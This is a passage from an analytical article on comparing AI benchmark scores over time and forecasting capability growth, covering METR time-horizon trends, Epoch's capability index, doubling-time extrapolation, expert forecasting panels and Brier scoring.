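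Dividing by 60% is reasonable only if models scored nothing on the faulty problems and those problems were no harder than the rest. A model can match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it. If errors were most common among the hardest problems, the remaining problems are easier than the original set, so the adjusted score overstates the model's ability. With saved results for each problem, an analyst could drop the faulty problems and recount instead of guessing.

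If a model has scores on both versions of a test, only its score on the corrected version enters the index. This also avoids double counting. Ho and colleagues point out that their method uses average scores for whole tests, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults from open-source projects, had to be treated differently. The Decoder reported that OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and said it no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had been trained on some of the problems. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI examined, or 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct repairs. A system that scores above about 84% on the full set must have passed some of these tests, either by luck or because it had memorized the expected answer.

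In the same month, Epoch also reran the benchmark with a changed setup, as gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes, and this may account for some of the improvement in scores. A chart that joined Epoch's old and new runs would have a break in it even though the tasks were identical.

Epoch's benchmarks still include SWE-bench Verified. There is a case for keeping it, since many systems from 2024 and 2025 were tested on it. Removing it would weaken the connection between those systems and later ones, and would require a refit, which can shift scores. But memorised answers distort the scores of newer models most, because their training data is more likely to include the problems. The better compromise is probably to keep the scores of systems trained before the problems spread and to stop adding new scores.

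### The case for and against item-response models

Epoch's curve comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The theory is usually applied to individual questions, each marked right or wrong. Ho and colleagues instead used each benchmark's average score, because many publishers don't release results for individual questions.

The main argument for these models is that they can compare systems that never took the same test, as Heron linked Egret to Stork. A saturated test is still useful for placing older systems. Some outside evidence also supports the ability scores. In the 2025 paper, they predicted METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. This check is no longer independent because Epoch has since added METR's horizons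 to the index.

The most obvious objection is that one number can't describe a system with uneven abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a system can work out where a picture was taken. A single score can hide these differences, and they can also bias the link between two tests. If every system that connects an old test to a new coding test is unusually good at coding, the fit will underestimate the new test's difficulty, and other companies' systems will look weak when they take it.

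New tests cause a related problem at the top of the scale. When nearly every system scores close to zero, the data lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then tends to overestimate the test's difficulty. The first system to do well on such a test may therefore get too high an ability score, which may fall as more results arrive.

Missing scores are another weakness, because developers can choose which results to publish. Epoch tries to reduce this problem by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, which report unflattering results too.

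The statistics may also be less reliable than they look. Costa cites simulations by Jiang and colleagues (2026) in which small, clustered or oddly distributed samples of models gave unstable difficulty estimates and rankings. Clustering is hard to avoid in AI. A school exam may have thousands of candidates who learned more or less separately, but ten models from one company may share training data and methods, and so provide much less information than ten independent models would.

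Costa also cites Habba and colleagues (2026) on fixed-parameter calibration, which adds new tests without refitting everything. The analyst freezes the old difficulties and estimates only the new ones. This keeps old scores stable and testing costs less, but it also preserves old mistakes. If the analyst had frozen the new test's slope and difficulty after the first fit, Stork's score would have stayed at 170, and Egret's 12% would have remained an unexplained miss. For a profile that people consult for months, freezing seems preferable, with a full refit at each scheduled revision. For research on long-run progress, refitting is better because accuracy matters more than stability.

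No statistical model can correct for a harness that nobody recorded. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the external scores in their data generally come from different harnesses. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had more control in its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Costa, CAISI combined an item-response model with fixed harnesses, token budgets, tasks it had kept private and a measure of cost. An index that collects other people's results mostly can't do this, because it doesn't run the tests itself.

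### Rules for keeping a series comparable

- Keep the conditions of the full capability claim with every score, and add the edition or download date of any index. The exact model version matters even for old systems: two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart differ by more than 4 points on Epoch's index.
- Before replacing a test, run the old and new versions on the same anchor systems. Choose weak, middling and strong ones from several developers. Include some open-weight models, whose files anyone can keep, since a company may withdraw the others.
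- Change the tasks and the harness at different times. If both have to change together, run at least a few anchors on the old tasks in the new harness.
- Save the result of every attempt at every task. Now that Heron's score covers only the 88 faults that the maintainers kept, Egret's needs a recount on the same 88 before anyone compares the two.
- Rerun the anchors, as well as the newest systems, when a new version comes out. Globaia stopped using another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, because its fifth version re-scored only the newest models and so could no longer show progress since 2023.
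- Take both numbers in any comparison from the same edition, and archive each edition before the next one replaces it.
- With fewer than ten anchors, don't treat a link as evidence that the scale has stayed the same. Costa's two links, with six and seven systems, could reliably detect only changes of about 25%.
- If nobody can rerun the old systems, leave a gap in the chart and start a new series.

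## Forecasting from measured trends

The simplest forward estimate extends a line fitted to a series of comparable scores. Forecasters often use METR's time horizons for this because they have risen in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale since 2019. AI systems would reach a time horizon of one working month in January 2027, May 2027 or February 2028, depending on which part of the line the forecaster extends.

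### How to extend a trend

1. Pick a target that somebody can check later. "AI can do a month of work" is too vague. "METR reports a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours for a publicly available model" is checkable, and 167 hours is about a month of full-time work.
2. Pick a series, keep to one version of the test if possible, and decide which systems count. Forecasters interested in the frontier usually keep only the models that set a record when they came out.
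3. Fit a curve to the series.
4. Extend the curve to the threshold and read off the date.
5. Widen the interval to cover errors that the fit ignores.
6. Hide the latest results, make the forecast again from an earlier date, and compare it with what happened.

For time horizons the curve is usually an exponential, which has a constant doubling time. With only two models, the doubling time is

d = (days between releases) / log₂(h₂/h₁)

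where h₁ and h₂ are the two horizons. On METR's newer suite, GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about 5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had one of 320 minutes. That is a 64-fold increase, or six doublings, in 560 days, so each doubling took about 93 days. With more models, the forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons.

METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on models from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. It decided against fitting an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because the data showed no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown, tiny changes in the early points can move the predicted ceiling enormously. This is a fair reason for not fitting an S-curve, but it isn't evidence against one, since the early part of an S-curve looks exponential.

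### Three doubling times from one series

| Doubling time | Data behind it | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | newer suite, models since 2024 | none published | 17-fold |
| about four months | newer suite, models since 2023 (131 days) | 107 to 161 days | 7- to 8-fold |
| 196 days | models since 2019, with old-suite values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | none published (162 to 223 on the old suite alone) | 3.6-fold |

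The figures in days come from METR's announcement of the newer suite. Newsroom America gives the round number "four months", and the closest figure in METR's announcement is 131 days. Adding more models has barely changed the two longer estimates. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives METR's later values, from 26 models, as 129 days since 2023 and 188 days for the whole period.

The windows give different results because progress was uneven. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023. Fourteen months later, GPT-4o reached only 5 minutes, half a doubling. A window that starts in 2023 includes this slow stretch, while one that starts in 2024 leaves most of it out.

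Doubling times estimated over very short windows are unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. By January 2026, with later releases added, the estimate from METR's old suite for the period since 2024 was 109 days, shorter than either earlier figure.

The choice of tasks also changes the trend. When METR switched task suites, its estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the trend since 2024. Estimated time horizons fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up comes from the change of tasks.

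### From 12 hours to a working month

METR's best estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. A working month is 13.9 times as long, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times (log₂ 13.9 ≈ 3.8) to reach it.

- At 89 days per doubling, this takes 338 days, until January 2027.
- At four months, it takes about 15 months, until May 2027.
- At 196 days, it takes 745 days, until February 2028.

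The choice of starting year affects the forecast date more than the statistical error in the slope does. The three windows give dates up to 13 months apart, while the 95% interval around the 131-day estimate gives a seven-month range, from March to October 2027. METR's interval covers how much the estimate might change with a new set of tasks, with the starting year held fixed.

The choice of starting year depends on what the forecaster thinks causes progress. Using the long window means assuming that the average pace since GPT-2 is a good guide to the next two years. Using the short one means assuming that recent methods will keep producing gains at the same rate, above all reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Measuring the slope more precisely cannot show which assumption is right. The window since 2023 seems a reasonable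 default because it contains both a slow period and a fast one, but a forecaster should still publish the dates from the other two windows.

The error in the starting point can be even larger. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and at four months per doubling, this alone spreads the forecast date from July 2026 to October 2027. Starting from the fitted line instead of the newest model averages out much of the noise in single measurements, but it doesn't reduce errors that all the models share.

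### Errors that the fit ignores

The horizon estimates all depend on how long tasks take humans, so errors in those times affect all of them. Even in the newer suite, METR has human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

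A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so the working month could be anywhere from 2.6 to 5.0 doublings away from Opus 4.6. Combined with the fastest and slowest doubling times, this widens the range to September 2026 through October 2028. ErnestScribbler also describes a bias that can't be tested with the public data. If the people who timed the hardest tasks were also the most skilled, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the trend would look slower than it is.

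The projection also extends far beyond the length of the tasks it is based on, which take people up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly linear relation between a task's difficulty for AI and the logarithm of the time it takes people must hold for longer tasks. If AI ability keeps rising steadily and 150-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than 30-hour ones, the horizon will jump to a month soon after it passes 30 hours. If the 150-hour tasks are much harder, the horizon will stall even though AI ability is rising as fast as before.

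Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's. The straight line on METR's chart may therefore track rising ability better than it tracks the length of tasks systems can complete, and converting ability into a working month may be the weakest step in the projection. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks, which should help, although its title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure".

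### Testing the method on earlier dates

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, made the same projection in March 2025 and estimated that AI would reach the working-month threshold between mid-2028 and mid-2031. All three dates above fall before that range.

A year of later data shows that the paper was right about exponential growth but estimated too slow a rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour in February 2025. With a doubling every seven months, the best model of February 2026 should have had a horizon of about 3 hours. METR measured 12 hours, and even the lower end of its confidence interval was 5 hours.

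Forecasts of AI progress have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On January 14, 2026, a forecaster who now works at METR published predictions for the year, and a month later thought those about software engineering were already much too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*).

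One year is a short test, and these examples come from people who wrote about their own forecasting errors. It would be better to fix the method in advance and apply it from many past dates, including dates just before the trend changed. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose such a date for their index of AI ability. They extended the trend up to the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Every model that set a new record after that was a reasoning model.

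### How Epoch found a change of speed

To look for a speed-up, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and let the data determine its date, which was April 2024. The best models gained 0.35 units of ability a year before the break and 0.69 after it, or 1.95 times as much. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, this is a change from about 8 points a year to about 16.

The evidence for the break is weaker than the precise figures make it look. The team had decided to count a speed-up only if the rate at least doubled, so the estimated 1.95-fold increase fell just short. When they ran the method on simulated data with no speed-up, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. METR's time horizons provide some support for the break, because their doubling time seems to have dropped from about seven months to four in the same year. The cause is unclear, since the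 break came several months before the first reasoning models.

For their forecast, Ho and colleagues used a single line through the whole period, with a slope of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Over three years, this adds about as much ability as three steps from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and gives a score of around 4.4 in October 2028. They convert this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula, where C is the ability score, is

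horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The ends of the interval agree with this formula only if a week has 168 hours, so these are calendar weeks. A score of 4.4 then gives 11 weeks, and 17 weeks would need a score of 4.5. Each tenth of a unit changes the horizon by about 45%, so rounding the score matters a lot. Even 11 calendar weeks are about 1,900 hours, nearly a year of full-time work.

By the same formula, a time horizon of one working month corresponds to a score of 3.74. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in August 2025, so a model would reach 3.74 in summer 2027 at 0.55 units a year, or around March 2027 at the faster rate seen since April 2024. The agreement with the dates given earlier isn't independent confirmation, because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's horizons.

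### Predicting agent scores in two steps

Agent benchmarks are hard to extrapolate from directly because they are new, few older models have been tested on them, and many of those scored close to zero. Costa cites *Forecasting frontier language model agent capabilities* by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), which describes a method for addressing this problem.

The first step predicts a general score from training compute (the amount of calculation used to train the model) or from the release date. One general score is an Elo rating, which is calculated from people's votes on which of two chatbot answers is better. Another is the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the variation between models. The second step uses an S-shaped curve to predict the agent score from the general score.

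Suppose the best model has an Elo rating of 1,200, ratings rise by 80 points a year, and success on an agent benchmark follows

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Elo − 1280)/40))

In an invented example, a model rated 1,200 succeeds on 12% of the tasks today. If ratings rise by 80 points a year, next year's model should succeed on 50% and the one after that on 88%. If ratings rise by 120 points instead, next year's success rate is 73%, so an error in the forecast rating carries over to the forecast success rate.

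Pimpale and colleagues compared six such methods by testing how well each predicted held-out results for 38 language models on a public leaderboard. For their forecasts, they chose the method that predicts Elo rating from release date, then agent score from Elo rating. The leaderboard consists of ordinary question-and-answer tests, so this backtest is only indirect evidence that the method works for agents.

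One forecast for early 2026 was that agents with an ordinary harness would solve 55% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and that agents with much better elicitation would solve 85%. In December 2025 the best score was around 81%, by Claude Opus 4.5. The higher forecast was close, and more accurate than that of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that predicted a score for mid-2025 that nobody had reached by December. The 81% score is weak evidence about the 55% forecast, which would need a test in the kind of ordinary harness it assumed.

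The predicted 85% is also just above the ceiling of about 84% that OpenAI's later audit of the benchmark implied. No curve fitted in early 2025 could have accounted for that ceiling.

### The missing compute figures

A forecaster who expects spending on computing power to slow down would want to predict ability from compute instead of from the date. Public data hardly allow this. Of the 62 systems in Costa's sample, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both.

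Only seven systems have both a compute estimate and a horizon. All 35 open-weight systems have compute estimates, but none has a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have horizons, but 19 of those lack compute estimates, including every one released in 2026. A line fitted to the seven would describe an earlier period, when companies disclosed more.

A forecaster also cannot fill gaps in the compute figures as though they were random. Whether a figure is public depends on the company, the date and whether the model can be downloaded, and all three probably correlate with the model's capability. Costa does not think this rules out forecasts from release dates, which need no compute figures. But those forecasts assume, usually implicitly, that compute and the other drivers of progress will keep growing as before.

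### Whether the line will continue

The best argument for extrapolation is its record. The horizon trend has held from GPT-2 to the models of 2026, through several changes in how companies train models, and recent forecasts that missed were mostly too low, so anyone who predicts a slowdown has to explain why it would come now.

The supply of compute could provide such a reason, since it depends on chips, money and electricity. Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effects of more compute and better algorithms. Their central estimate is that better algorithms alone would add 0.3 units of ability a year, of the total 0.55. At that rate, horizons would double about every seven and a half months and reach a working month in mid-2028. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5, and is probably too high because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

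*METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the pace since 2024 will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. A company that spends 1% of its compute budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending tenfold by raising the total budget 9%, but a company that already spends half would need 5.5 times its budget. This is a good argument against extending the 89-day trend for long, but a weaker one against the 196-day trend, most of which came before the reinforcement learning boom.

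METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that algorithms, compute or data would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

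AI-assisted research could instead push the trend line upwards. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic dating from October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, though Zvi accepts that one could argue this from public models alone. However, METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

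If the doubling time had dropped from four months to two starting in February 2026, the time horizon would have reached one working month by late September. METR's longer tasks should soon make it possible to test a scenario this fast, at least for models METR can examine.

Naam also questions whether the growth rate measured on METR's tasks applies to real work. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 89 days, it will exceed a year by the end of 2027. Naam points out that in OpenAI's own research, the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than such projections imply.

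OpenAI's published success rates suggest that this depends on the level of reliability. A rough curve through its agents' success rates on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is weak evidence, because both 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data and the mix of tasks may have changed. Still, it fits Naam's observation, and it suggests that agents' ability to succeed some of the time is improving much faster than their ability to succeed reliably.

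Extending the measured trend seems the best starting point for forecasts about a year ahead, with an uncertainty interval much wider than the one the statistical fit gives. For three years ahead, the assumptions about compute and AI-assisted research matter more than the fit. A forecaster would do better to give separate dates for a slowdown, a steady trend and an acceleration, with a probability for each.

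### What to disclose with a forecast

Costa lists six things that a forecast should report at minimum. Here they are for the working-month projection.

| What to report | The working-month projection |
|---|---|
| The target, the tasks it covers and the quantity to be estimated | the first public model with a 50% horizon of at least 167 hours on software tasks like METR's |
| The test, its version, changes to its tasks and the link between versions | METR's newer suite, with three old-suite values in the 196-day series and no adjustment for the change |
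| The exact model, harness, tools, scoring and inference budget | Opus 4.6 in METR's harness, with automatic scoring and METR's token limits |
| The systems with data on both the predictor and the outcome, and the treatment of gaps | release dates are public, but METR had not measured some leading models, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| The sources, how far they depend on one another, and any independent replication | every horizon comes from METR, so errors in its tasks affect the whole series |
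| A backtest fixed in advance, with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities or a count of how often the intervals held | one informal check, in which the seven-month trend predicted 3 hours and METR measured 12 |

The last row is the weakest. A forecaster who chose the 89-day trend after seeing that miss would need new data to test the choice. METR's 2027 results will be the first to cover a full year.

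## Forecasting by expert judgement and scoring the result

Anyone who extends a trend still has to decide which years to fit and whether growth will slow. A panel combines many people's answers to questions like these. It can also forecast events that have no measured trend, such as whether AI will help solve a famous problem in mathematics.

### How a panel makes a forecast

The organisers first write a question that somebody can settle later. For Heron's successors, the question might be "By June 30, 2027, will a system on public sale repair at least half of the day-long faults in the test collection for at most $10 each?" They then write a resolution rule that states whose test counts and what happens if the maintainers withdraw more tasks.

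Each panelist gives a probability. For questions about a quantity, panelists usually give quantiles instead. A 25th percentile of 9% means that the panelist sees a one-in-four chance of a result below 9%.

Suppose five panelists answer the Heron question with 40%, 55%, 70%, 80% and 95%. The median is 70% and the mean is 68%. Another five might answer 10%, 15%, 70%, 90% and 95%, which gives the same median but a mean of 56%. The second panel is split into two camps, which the median alone doesn't show. Organisers tend to prefer the median because one extreme answer can't move it far. The mean has the advantage that the probabilities of several exclusive outcomes still add up to 100%.

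Questions can fail even after careful checking. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) dropped a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) describes a subtler problem in the same study. The panel had estimated what percentage of its members would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the study presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute later corrected the wording.

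### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The institute has surveyed this panel roughly once a month since June 2025, asking five or six questions each time. In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 a year, see background data with each question and write down the reasons for their answers.

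People with strong views may be more willing to take part. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave over-represented groups less weight, the results barely changed, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

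The median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. There are several ways to report the spread around that figure.

| Measure of spread | Range |
|---|---|
| the middle half of the experts' central estimates | 9% to 30% |
| the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles | 9% to 28% |
| the middle half of the pooled distribution | 7% to 35% |

The pooled distribution combines every expert's whole range of possible outcomes, so it includes disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Its variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. For work hours in 2030, the standard deviation is 22 percentage points, and individual uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance. A typical expert's own standard deviation is therefore about 16 points, and the standard deviation of the experts' means is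 about 15. Across all such questions the split is close to even, so reporting only the range of central estimates would omit about half of the uncertainty. The pooled distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast, because pooling well-calibrated forecasts this way can produce a badly calibrated one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Two of the survey's questions were about METR's 80% time horizon.

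| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| year in which the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, while the survey was still running, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' median forecast was then only 18 minutes above the record, with almost eight months of the year left.

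Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 31 implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace since 2019. With a doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours. The median expert therefore either expected a slowdown or relied on the long-run trend. One reading isn't enough to tell which assumption was better, because the record rises in jumps whenever METR measures a strong new model.

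### The Brier score and interval coverage

The usual score for a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, and 0.25 for saying either 50% or 90%. But if only the top few forecasters win prizes, giving more extreme answers than they believe can improve their chances of winning.

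Scores take a long time to become informative. On events that happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 per question, while luck moves the gap on a single question by about 0.09. They would need to answer about 340 independent questions before the expected gap was twice its standard error. At five or six questions a month, the institute's panel would take about five years to ask that many, and some of its questions don't resolve until 2040.

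Scores on different questions are also hard to compare because some questions are easier. ForecastBench, a leaderboard for AI forecasting systems, compares them with superforecasters who answered other questions in mid-2024, and adjusts for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that the comparison is partly an extrapolation. The objection is correct, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters.

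The simplest check on a forecaster's ranges is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. About half should fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If only 5 of 20 do, the ranges are probably too narrow, since luck alone would produce a result that low about 2% of the time. A count of 8 out of 20 would be unremarkable. Both readings assume the questions are independent, and AI questions often aren't, because one strong new model can push ten benchmark scores above everyone's ranges.

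A forecaster can also get perfect coverage with useless ranges, by answering "0% to 100%" to half the questions and giving an impossible range for the rest. The institute therefore uses a score that also depends on how far each quantile is from the outcome. For a 25th percentile, the score penalises an estimate that is too high three times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The reverse is true for a 75th percentile, and for a median the two penalties are equal.

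### What a loose resolution rule costs

Nikola informally polled METR's staff about the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. The record at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. Interpolating between the two on a logarithmic scale gives a median of about 22 hours. That is three doublings of the record in roughly a year, or one every four months.

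The forecasts applied only if METR reported a comparable figure, which was uncertain because it had too few tasks longer than eight hours. On average, the staff put the chance of an unambiguous result at about 60%. Combined with their average forecast of 68% for a figure above 16 hours, this gives roughly a 41% chance of a clear figure above 16 hours, 19% of a clear figure at or below it, and 40% of no clear result. Quoting the 68% alone would omit the chance of no clear result, which was about twice the chance of a clear figure at or below 16 hours.

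In May, METR gave the early version of Claude Mythos a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and said its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. If the question had to be settled on that estimate, the staff's score would depend on how the judge interpreted "exceed".

| Ruling | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| yes, it exceeded 16 hours | (0.68 − 1)² | 0.10 |
| no, it did not | (0.68 − 0)² | 0.46 |
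| ambiguous | none | no score |

The same forecast therefore scores either much better or much worse than always answering 50%. Adding a sentence to the rule, such as "A lower bound of 16 hours or more counts as yes," would have prevented this.

Prediction markets have the same difficulty. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, a play-money market, at one point gave a 71% chance to a horizon above 16 hours. Its rule refers to the longest horizon "as measured by METR" but doesn't mention lower bounds. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* does warn traders that it may end without a result. A trader also posted the staff poll there, so the 68% and the 71% may not be independent.

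### How well experts have forecast AI

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The miss is real but smaller than it looks. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five correct answers, and a 95% interval for the model's underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. A commenter on the post noted that the four previous leaders had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those AI could already solve. When a question is about the highest score, luck can also raise the result, because each new model is another attempt.

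An earlier tournament produced similar results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that AI achieved on three benchmarks, while superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. Scored as yes-or-no questions, these forecasts have average Brier scores of 0.50 for the experts and 0.77 for the superforecasters, both far worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Yet the two groups did about equally well across all 38 questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and both easily beat educated members of the public, so their general forecasting skill didn't carry over to AI benchmarks.

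A group with very different views forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and its social media account. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
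|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
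| Americans who call technology the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, a little too high on one and too low on two. They underestimated revenue by almost half, even though few groups were more optimistic about AI. Part of that error came from starting from OpenAI's August 2024 revenue. Applied to revenue from the end of that year, their usual assumption of two- to threefold growth would have given at most about $19 billion.

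The same people estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three levels rose. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had answered 50% each time, but three questions are too few to say much about their accuracy. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

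Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later, so these results do not favour people who expect it soon. A forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of when AI will replace human workers.

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, bases its forecasts on a quantitative model and adjusts them by judgement. Its staff also entered the 2025 survey. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of them did worst on RE-Bench, where they had predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. The project has published forecasts for 2026 as well, so readers can check whether its staff still overestimate the pace of progress.

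### Forecasts with distant or shifting targets

The record above covers questions that resolved within a few years. No such record exists for artificial general intelligence because, as RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, it hasn't arrived. The review cites a study of 95 older predictions about AI in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or those in past failed predictions. According to the review, it is also doubtful that accuracy on short-term, precise questions carries over to long-term, vague ones. Nobody has shown whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more here.

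The definition alone can move a forecast by decades. In one survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's main question from spring 2026 is more precise than most. It requires a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But a footnote in the same post describes a different standard, a system that beats top human performance on most such tasks.

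For the main question, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date for that agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that they don't, the overall chance is about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and reaches 50% around 2057.

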